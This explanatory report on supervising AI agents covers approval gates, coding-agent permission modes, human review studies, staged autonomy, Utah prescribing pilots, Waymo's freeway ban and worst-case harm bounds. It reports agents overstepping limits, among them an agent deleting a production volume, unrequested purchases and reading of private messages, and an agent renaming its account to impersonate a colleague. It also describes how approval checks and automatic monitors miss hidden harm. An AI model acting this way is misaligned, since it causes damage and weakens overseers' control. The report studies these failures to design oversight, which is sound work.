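No engineer sees the automated tickets as the agent handles them. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a cross-section of them, using the agent's record of how it classified each ticket and how confident it was. IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the reviewer should also compare what the employee asked for with what changed.

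This division greatly reduces the time spent on review. If the help desk received 1,000 tickets a month and each approval took five minutes, engineers would spend 25 hours a month approving the middle group. Approving the routine tickets too would take another 50 hours. Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rates, so the case illustrates how to divide the work but is not evidence that the division is safe.

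### A request for the payroll folder

Dayos automates access requests but doesn't let the agent change permissions, even though granting someone access is a permission change. The company presumably separates routine requests from sensitive ones, but its published examples don't show how.

Suppose an employee asks for access to the payroll folder. Granting it by mistake would expose every colleague's salary, which is more than a low-severity error. An engineer could remove the access within seconds but could not undo the disclosure. Review would be easy because the payroll manager would only need to answer one short question. Dayos's three criteria therefore all favour requiring approval, even though this type of ticket seems suited to automation. The payroll manager is also a better approver than an IT engineer, who may not know who is entitled to see the folder.

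The employee's confirmation is no protection here, because it shows that the agent understood the request but not that the employee is entitled to what they asked for. Confirmation is equally weak for password resets, since an attacker posing as an employee would confirm the reset. The audit might not find the mistake for two weeks, and would miss it if the ticket wasn't in the sample.

Dayos could fix this by sorting access requests by what they open. The agent might grant access to the office calendar by itself but send requests for payroll, customer data and administrator accounts to the person responsible for each. It could still misread a ticket and put it in the wrong group. The rule would be much more reliable if the credential for routine tickets could not grant access to the payroll folder, because a payroll request misclassified as routine would then fail.

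### What governments advise

ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies were more cautious in their May 2026 guidance. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead. By that standard, even Dayos's password resets are questionable, because a mistaken reset can give the wrong person access to an employee's account.

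The agencies also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge whether it needs permission. Liu and colleagues found that models often fail to hold back when they should.

The agencies say that actions such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records need approval. They want a person to review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Several agents may be a weak check if they run on the same model, since they could all make the same mistake.

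This advice is useful even for an agent restricted to low-risk tasks. Such an agent should never need to delete critical records, but the agencies also warn that it could move into riskier activities on its own. PocketOS's agent, for example, was doing a routine job in staging when it deleted the production volume.

Singapore's framework is voluntary and more permissive. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework doesn't confine agents to low-risk work, and it allows anything from a person approving every action to a person only observing. IMDA asks organisations to assess the risks, set limits, and decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's examples, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels go through a quick review, while those at the highest need closer scrutiny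 and software that enforces policy while they run. Like the six agencies, IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike either of these. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or override its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the duty would cover an agent that shortlists job applicants, but probably not most coding or help-desk agents.

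Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery and medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the rest.

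### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents offer the best evidence of how approval works in practice, because millions of people use them and some developers publish data. Most have several permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, recorded that Claude Code could only read files by default and needed approval to edit them or run commands. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

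| Product and setting | What happens without a person | When a person or reviewer steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | Reading files in the project folder | The user approves edits and commands |
| Claude Code, auto | Actions that the user's rules or the checking model allow | The user approves actions after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Everything | No approval step |
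| Tencent's CodeBuddy, default | Reading files | The user approves edits once per session, and commands once per project or per command |
| OpenAI's Codex, default sandbox with automatic review | Work inside the project folder, without internet access | An automatic reviewer checks requests to go outside it |

A downloaded project can contain a settings file, which an attacker could use to loosen permissions for whoever opens the project. According to the *Handbook*, Claude Code doesn't let a project's own settings turn on auto mode, and it uses manual mode if those settings are meant to bypass all permissions.

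Many users had already loosened manual mode themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python. Python can run any code, including code that deletes files, so a rule allowing it permits almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed, and without an automatic check these users would realistically have had none.

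CodeBuddy's permanent approvals could create the same gap. Tencent told IMDA that CodeBuddy asks again if a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, such as a request for a web page that also includes an instruction to write a file. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, which helps if the explanation is accurate.

### How carefully people review prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. When Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject them because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

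Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because the right answer was known. Each paid tester saw one such command among ordinary prompts. Testers caught 13.6% of the commands overall, but the catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. People added little as a second check in these conditions, where the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command ran. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably be more careful, but the decline over a session would still be a concern.

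In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action, another reviewed only the ten that a model had flagged, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

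| | Approve every action | Model picks what to review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts per person** | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| **Unrequested actions blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| **Time spent, including setting rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model had picked out all seven unrequested actions, so participants in the second group had approved every one that went ahead. Seeing 10 prompts instead of 18 didn't make people stricter. In the third group, participants could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

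The study shows that a person's approval is weak evidence that an action was part of the original task. It doesn't prove that participants made mistakes, because someone who approves a lounge pass may want one, and the money was imaginary. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the second was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

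Approval prompts also often leave out what people need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

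### The disagreement over fewer prompts

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy argues that requiring human approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic would rather regulators focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. However, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This shows that users pay attention, but it doesn't show that they would stop a dangerous action in time, and Crane didn't do so when he was watching the PocketOS agent.

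Step-by-step approval also seems to become less common as tasks get more complex. In Anthropic's data from business customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The case against relying on an automatic check is that it also fails, and then nobody sees the action before it takes effect. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe and that auto mode is an improvement, but objects that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned a test of such attacks, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09%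 succeeded against its latest models even with permission checks bypassed, so most of the resistance came from the models, and the test gives little evidence of what auto mode added.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports auto mode, but users chose their own modes and may have been doing different work. The sample contained only flagged sessions, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary use.

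Text-based checks, whether by a person or a model, can also miss harm that a command's text doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally removes temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can remove rubbish in one folder and source code in another. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an apparently harmless tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval step and in 62.7% with auto mode. They used a cheaper agent and a substitute for Anthropic's checking model, so these figures don't measure the product as sold. But a better model would also struggle to catch this kind of harm, because it isn't visible in the command.

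Their alternative, called Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed, and shows the result to a checking model. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Without the record of effects, the same checking model blocked 61.8% of these tasks. In one case, the agent ran a database migration that also dropped three tables. Caper detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the change. Caper can't undo an email or a payment once it has left the sandbox. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-harm test, so others should repeat the comparison.

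There is fairly strong evidence that people review long series of routine commands badly, but much weaker evidence that they review a few important decisions badly. None of these studies tested how well an engineer with time, relevant knowledge and a clear account of the effects judges a single production change. An organisation therefore has good reason to drop approval prompts for routine actions, but little reason to drop them for its most serious ones.

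### How enforced limits change the trade

If approval prompts are the only protection, each prompt an organisation removes leaves another action unsupervised. Enforced limits, such as a sandbox, make removing prompts less risky. Suppose a coding agent runs 200 commands a day, of which 190 affect only a disposable copy of the project and ten could affect something outside it. Without a sandbox, the engineer has to treat all 200 as potentially dangerous. Reviewing them at 20 seconds each takes over an hour, and the ten important ones look much like the rest. With a sandbox, the 190 can run without prompts because they can't reach anything that matters. The engineer can then spend two minutes on each of the other ten and finish in 20 minutes.

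*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same trade-off between fatigue and security. Telling an agent to stop asking reduces the prompts but also expands what it may do, in a way that is easy to miss. Automatic approval inside a sandbox limits the agent's actions, but only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. A production token left in the project folder would make some of the 190 unreviewed commands dangerous again.

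An agent that deals with customers can't work entirely in a sandbox, but other limits can serve the same purpose. A shop's payment system could let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 and require a manager's approval for larger ones. The manager would see few requests, and the agent couldn't exceed the limit by misjudging a case. It could still split a $500 refund into ten $50 refunds, so the shop would also need to limit the total.

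Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, generalise this approach for agents that run networks and cloud services. They define each level of autonomy by the tools the agent may read from, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it can't bypass. Under this definition, a company that raises an agent's autonomy by turning off approval prompts must also state what the agent can then change and what will still stop it. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 sources and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change live systems.

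A common compromise is to let an agent investigate alone but require approval for changes. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a security system that chooses its own queries when it suspects an intrusion, but can't isolate a computer until a person clicks to approve. The median time from detection to approval was 6.3 seconds. If a real analyst gave the approval, the review may have been nominal, because there was almost no time to consider whether isolating the computer would stop the attacker or merely disrupt the business.

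IMDA suggests watching for this by tracking how quickly people respond to requests and how often they reject or change them. Neither measure is conclusive, because a reviewer who approves everything may be careless or may be supervising a very good agent. An organisation can tell which by occasionally adding a harmless request that ought to be refused, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers approve it, the organisation should treat that type of action as unsupervised when deciding which limits to enforce.

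## When should an agent's permissions be widened or withdrawn?

An organisation can relax supervision of an agent's actions in stages as reviewed cases accumulate, and tighten it again when something goes wrong. Widening a permission should take much more evidence than withdrawing it. A clean record rules out only fairly common failures, while two or three failures may be enough to show that an agent is worse than its owner assumed.

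### Five stages of supervision

The shop could introduce refunds by its customer-service agent like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| **Observe** | Logs the refund it would have made | Handles the request as usual and compares the two decisions later |
| **Propose** | Recommends a refund | Issues it with the manager's own login |
| **Act with approval** | Prepares the refund and waits at an approval gate | Approves, changes or rejects each one |
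| **Act with later review** | Issues the refund | Reads every refund the next morning |
| **Act with sampled audits** | Issues the refund | Reads a random sample |

The agent doesn't need a credential that can move money until the third stage. From the fourth stage on, a wrong refund reaches someone's account before the manager sees it, so the shop must be able to recover the money or afford the loss.

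Approvals alone are a poor measure of an agent's performance. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or its target. The approval rate is 100%, yet an agent acting alone would have made an error every time. The shop therefore has to count the proposals that the manager changed, rejected or left to expire. If a customer complains three weeks later, the shop also has to link the complaint to the original refund, or it will count a failure as a success.

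### One class of action at a time

Jarmak's rule is to widen an agent's authority separately for each class of action, because success in one class is no evidence about another. Hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace the credentials a company's systems use. Another restart can often fix a bad one, but a botched credential change may lock out the engineers who would repair it.

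An agent's reliability may differ greatly even between related jobs. Suppose a company's agents succeed at 80% of tasks that involve monitoring a program, but only 25% of those that involve writing one. A manager who let them write programs because of their monitoring record would see them fail at three-quarters of the new tasks. These rates measure how often the agents finish the work, not how often they cause damage, so they don't show which job is more dangerous.

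An agent's failures at one type of task are better evidence of how it will do at other types than its successes are. If a shop's agent refunds the wrong customer because it confuses two people with the same name, the shop should also doubt the address changes the agent makes.

Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the pilot, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew drugs in that class on its own. A clean record with blood-pressure drugs therefore doesn't count toward any other class. After the first 250, physicians check a random sample of about 10% of renewals.

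Narrow classes make the evidence more relevant but slower to collect. Twenty drug classes would need 5,000 reviews instead of 250, and a rarely prescribed class might never reach its quota.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate *p*, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of one success is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance at 5%:

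(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which means that an agent with any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. The true rate doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the organisation knew beforehand.

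The bound shows how many clean cases are needed to widen a permission. The manager's review of a refund costs $1.30. On $20 refunds, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 6.5%, and 46 clean refunds are enough to support a rate that low. On $2,000 refunds the threshold is 0.065%, which takes about 4,600 clean refunds. Jarmak quotes a practitioner's suggestion that a team widen a permission once people approve about 95% of proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the figure. A single threshold also ignores how much each error costs. An error rate of one in 20 would be tolerable for the small refunds but would cost an average of $100 on each large one.

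For some actions, an agent can't realistically build a record long enough to justify wider permissions. In the earlier example, deleting production tables broke even at one mistake in 40,000 deletions. Showing that an agent was that reliable would take 120,000 deletions without a mistake, or more than 16 years at 20 a day. Jarmak concludes that the local record may never justify wider autonomy for an action with rare but serious failures, and would permanently require human approval for irreversible actions with a large blast radius.

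### Utah's acne pilot

In autumn 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the state's three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

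If the first 100 patients produced no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%. After 500 error-free cases it would be about 0.6%, or 0.5% if those 500 were in addition to the first 100. Samples of this size are large enough to find common mistakes, such as choosing too strong a cream, but would probably miss a dangerous error that affects one patient in 10,000.

Limiting the pilot's scope protects patients from rare errors better than relying on its record does. The system chooses only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. The state's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), covers only the services in the company's proposal, and every party must sign any change to the proposal. Good results with creams therefore don't entitle the company to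 start prescribing tablets.

The first stage is unlikely to be error-free if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, so a physician might reject up to about four of the first 100. Four errors in 100 would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 9%, compared with 3% for zero errors. But two competent dermatologists may prefer different creams, so a disagreement isn't always a mistake. The reviewers need to define failure before they see the results.

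Another Utah pilot sets numerical thresholds for relaxing review. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 requests handled by a system from the company Legion before any prescription reaches the pharmacy. If they agree with more than 98% of its decisions, they review the next 1,000 requests after any prescription has reached the pharmacy. If they agree with more than 99% of those decisions, they move to reviewing monthly random samples.

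The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a rate of 1% would fail about one time in nine. The second stage gives the state another chance to catch a system that passed the first by luck, but by then patients are receiving its prescriptions before any physician has checked them.

### Where the calculation breaks down

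The 3/*n* bound assumes that every case is an independent test of the same thing. Suppose an acne system misjudges photographs of dark skin, and only three of the first 100 patients have dark skin. If all 100 cases are clean, the bound for all patients is 3%, but the three clean cases are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% among patients with dark skin. Counting repeated requests from one customer, or a hundred refunds from one faulty batch of lamps, as separate tests also overstates the evidence.

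The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If a physician catches only half the errors, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to about 6% after 100 clean cases. If reviewers approve actions without checking them, a bad agent can have a perfect record.

Once a company moves to sampling, only the sampled cases count toward the bound on the error rate. If a physician finds no errors in a 10% sample of 10,000 renewals, the bound is 3 in 1,000, not 3 in 10,000. Sampling can also be slow to reveal a decline in accuracy. If the error rate rose to 5%, a weekly sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including an error in the first week. If it rose to only 1%, the chance would be 18%.

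A team can also invalidate the calculation by repeating the test until the agent passes. Suppose the team requires 100 clean cases in a row and restarts the count after each failure without changing anything. An agent with a 3% failure rate will pass after an average of about 670 cases. The team would then report a clean run of 100 and leave out roughly 20 failures. The record should include the earlier cases unless somebody has fixed the cause of the failures.

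### What should restart the count

According to Jarmak, an agent's track record applies only to the configuration that produced it, so its permissions need to be reconsidered when the model version, prompts or harness change. A change of reviewer also matters, because the record partly reflects what the previous reviewer noticed and approved.

The same reasoning applies to tools and data. If the shop connects its refund agent to a second payment service, the old record doesn't show how the agent handles that service's errors. If the shop starts accepting orders from an online marketplace, the agent will receive customer names and order numbers in an unfamiliar format. The shop should restart the count for the affected refunds, but it can keep the record for orders that still arrive the old way.

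A tenfold rise in volume doesn't by itself make the earlier error rate wrong, but it produces ten times as many errors. Growth can also bring in new kinds of customer or overload reviewers, and then the earlier rate no longer applies.

Frequent model updates limit how much an organisation can learn about each version. An agent that takes ten actions a day for 90 days before its developer replaces the model produces 900 cases, which can't support a bound below about 0.33%. If its supplier allows, the organisation can keep each version for longer. It can also run the new model on stored cases and compare the decisions, which takes hours instead of months. A new model that does well on them might reasonably resume at approval or later review instead of going back to observation. But stored cases can't show how customers would have responded to a different decision, and they don't include problems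 that hadn't yet occurred.

### Triggers for withdrawal

Suppose the shop will tolerate one wrong refund in 1,000. An agent that meets this standard has a 90% chance of handling 100 refunds without error, but an agent with ten times the error rate still has a 37% chance. A hundred correct refunds are therefore weak evidence that the agent meets the standard. Two wrong refunds among the first 100 are much stronger evidence that it doesn't, because an agent that met the standard would make two or more errors less than 0.5% of the time. The shop should immediately go back to approving refunds itself and investigate afterwards.

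A single serious failure, such as sending a customer's bank details to a stranger, should be enough for an agent to lose permissions. Attempts blocked by an enforced limit are also useful warnings. If the payment system rejects a $400 refund because the agent's cap is $50, the shop has lost nothing but has learned that the agent tried to exceed its authority.

Some reasons to withdraw an agent's permissions have nothing to do with its conduct. Reviewing its actions afterwards offers no protection if the reviewer has left or the log has stopped recording. If an agent's mistakes were tolerable because of nightly backups, it needs closer supervision once the backups fail.

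The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end its pilot with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, without first proving a failure rate. The state can also narrow the pilot by amending the proposal in writing. Doctronic must report any patient harm it learns of.

Officials can still disagree about when to use that power. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes the board's concern as a lack of necessary clinical oversight and responds that the final agreement contains robust safeguards. The board and the department disagreed about whether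 the arrangement was acceptable at all, so a numerical trigger would not have resolved the dispute. Triggers agreed in advance are more useful when everyone accepts the pilot but may later disagree about its results.

Withdrawal also requires someone to take over the work. If the shop has reassigned everyone who used to handle refunds, it can't easily return to manual approval. Jarmak recommends setting aside practice time for the people who must deal with rare failures, because automation removes the routine work that kept them skilled. The evidence for this loss of skill comes from industrial control rooms, but it seems at least as likely in an office.

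### Removing Waymo from California's freeways

A system can lose some permissions and keep others. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. The cars aren't AI agents in the sense of language models with tools, but the regulator also had to choose which permission to remove.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and that the cars hit nothing. The DMV still banned Waymo from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated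 entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

This was the second interruption that year. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May because of the same problem, reported more than a dozen incursions to federal regulators in June, and later resumed the rides. The recurrence suggests that the repair was inadequate, or that nobody had tested it enough in the conditions that caused the fault. Freeway trips that never meet a construction closure don't test how the cars handle one, however many trips there are.

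The DMV's restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so its cars have in effect returned to supervised driving there. Before they drive on freeways alone again, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This condition addresses the failure directly, which more ordinary driving might not do.

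Waymo also chose to pause freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. This was sensible if the cars share software, since a fault found in one state probably exists in the others.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying permission for a reliable system denies people its benefits. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that were true on freeways, restricting the cars there would cause injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with people on freeways, let alone in construction zones.

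Doctronic makes a similar argument about medicine. In a passage quoted by Medical Economics (2026), the company describes a patient who runs out of blood-pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. This is a good reason to run the pilot but a weaker reason to skip its first stage, in which a physician checks the system's decision before it reaches the pharmacy. That check should delay the patient by far less than three weeks. The first stage's main drawbacks are that it takes up physicians' time and limits how many patients the system can serve.

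Review also costs less per week where evidence accumulates slowly, because there are fewer actions to approve. If the shop made two $2,000 refunds a week, it would need 44 years to collect 4,600 clean ones, but approving both would cost only $2.60 a week, so it could keep doing so indefinitely. If it made 200 a day, it would spend $260 a day on approvals but have its evidence in just over three weeks.

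The objection is strongest for actions that are rare and urgent. An agent that restores a shop's failed payment system might do so four times a year, so its live record will always be short, yet each minute of waiting for approval costs the shop $500. Rehearsing the repair hundreds of times on a copy of the system is the best substitute for a live record, although it can't reproduce every condition of a real outage. The shop could then let the agent make that one repair alone, provided the shop can reverse the repair and afford the damage if it goes wrong.

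## How can the largest possible harm from an unsupervised action be estimated?

A company needs to know how large an agent's mistake could be before it can decide whether it could bear the loss. The agent's permissions are a better guide to this than its track record, because a period without serious mistakes gives little information about the worst possible one. The largest possible loss is easy to calculate for refunds and harder to calculate for a database that other systems depend on. There is no agreed way to put a monetary value on harms such as a leaked medical record.

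### Three estimates for one permission

A bound is the most harm that an agent's permissions allow, however unlikely that harm is. A stress estimate is the loss in a severe but plausible case that someone has described in advance. An expected loss is the average loss over every case, including the many in which nothing goes wrong.

Suppose an agent at a small online shop issues refunds unsupervised from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. It normally makes 50 refunds a night, averaging $20, and sends one in 100 to the wrong customer, so the expected loss is $10 a night. For a stress estimate, the owner imagines a product recall on the same night as a faulty update that makes the agent accept every request. If 15 customers an hour ask for an average of $120, the agent pays out $14,400 by morning. The payment system's limits set the upper bound. It accepts refunds of up to $200 each and up to 60 an hour, so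 one action can cost at most $200 and the whole night at most $96,000.

The owner needs the $10 figure to judge whether the agent is cheaper than an employee, the $14,400 figure to decide how much cash to have ready for a bad night, and the $96,000 figure to judge whether a failure of the refund tool could put the shop out of business. A small expected loss doesn't mean the other two figures are small.

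*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, and it separates expected loss from stressed loss in much the same way. To assess stressed loss, the assessor lists the assumptions behind a scenario and asks whether the organisation could withstand the result, without estimating how likely the scenario is. The method requires at least one such scenario for every serious type of harm, and a favourable expected loss can't replace it. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

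Banks and insurers also use tail measures, such as the loss they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. Srivastava would allow these only where there is good evidence of how often losses of each size occur. Without it, the assessor should report scenarios and bounds instead of inventing a tail figure. This is a sensible rule for agents. A shop with 200 nights of records has only about two nights from which to learn about the worst 1%, and there may be no real failure in either.

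The estimate can also depend heavily on which tail measure the assessor picks. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated a fleet of customer-service agents using invented settings. With no safeguards, the loss exceeded about $17,000 in 1% of sessions, but the average loss within that 1% was about $166,000.

A bound avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, argue that such predictions can never be fully reliable, offering a proof that no program can examine an arbitrary agent and always determine whether some input would make it break a rule. An agent with permission to read email might summarise meeting notes or extract password reset links, depending on what the messages contain. The proof assumes agents that can run indefinitely,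 so it doesn't rule out useful evidence about a particular agent. Someone calculating a bound can assume the worst use of each permission, whether or not the agent would ever choose it.

### Finding the worst the agent could do

To calculate an upper bound on harm, an engineer starts by tracing the agent's effective permissions through every credential and system it can reach. Nagaraj and Lee would also count permissions the agent has never used, because an attacker may activate them.

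Next, the engineer traces what depends on each possible change. If an agent changes the price of a $180 lamp to $18 in a database, the edit costs nothing by itself, but the website will show the new price, and customers could order all 500 lamps in stock before morning. The shop would then have to give up $81,000 in revenue or cancel hundreds of orders.

The engineer then picks the most damaging action the credential allows on each system. For a database, this is usually deletion, although slow corruption can be worse if it spreads into the backups.

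The engineer waits until this point to subtract what the shop could recover, and does so only if someone has tested the recovery. The remainder is the residual loss. The engineer should not count a backup that nobody has ever restored, since it may be incomplete. Srivastava similarly counts a safeguard against serious harm only after someone has measured its performance against a target set in advance, and preferably after an independent team has checked the result.

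Rolling back the agent itself may recover little. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' memory and plans to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, so the proportions may differ for agents that run a business.

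One of their examples shows how a rollback can leave damage in place. An agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited the remaining 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed and the message sent. Wang and colleagues also warn that a restored agent can repeat payments it has already made. Ordinary software prevents this by recognising duplicate requests, but a model writes the request again and may word it differently.

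Finally, the engineer multiplies the residual loss by the number of times the agent could repeat the action during the exposure window, which runs from the agent's first harmful action until someone cuts off its access. An alarm alone doesn't end the window. The engineer should base the number of repeats on an enforced limit rather than the agent's usual pace. The shop's agent makes about six refunds an hour, but if the payment system would accept 6,000 an hour, the engineer should use 6,000. Some actions, such as deleting a particular database, can happen only once.

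Monitoring doesn't lower the bound on harm, because the worst failure could be one that it misses. It prevents a loss only if it detects the failure, someone responds in time and the response works. In an invented example, Srivastava supposes that detection succeeds 70–90% of the time and each of the other two steps 60–80%. Together they would contain between 25% and 58% of failures, which would lower the expected loss considerably.

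### One night at the shop

The shop's owner could lower the $96,000 bound by having the payment system enforce a cap of $5,000 a day. The new bound would be $10,000 because the night spans two calendar days. At full speed, the agent would reach the cap in 25 minutes, and again 25 minutes after midnight. In the recall scenario, the agent would pay out $3,600 before midnight and $5,000 after it, so the stress estimate falls from $14,400 to $8,600. The expected loss stays at $10 because an ordinary night's refunds total only about $1,000.

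The same agent can delete the orders database. The shop takes $2,000 an hour in orders and makes one backup a day. Its engineers have rehearsed a full restoration, which took six hours, so the outage would cost $12,000. The shop would also lose every order placed since the last backup. That could be 24 hours of orders, worth $48,000, which brings the total to $60,000.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Most it could cost |
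|---|---|---|
| Makes one wrong refund | One refund at the limit | $200 |
| Makes refunds all night | $200 × 60 an hour × 8 hours | $96,000 |
| Makes refunds all night under a daily cap | $5,000 before midnight and $5,000 after | $10,000 |
| Deletes the orders database | (6 + 24 hours) × $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Deletes the database and its backups | The six-hour restoration is no longer possible | No reliable figure |

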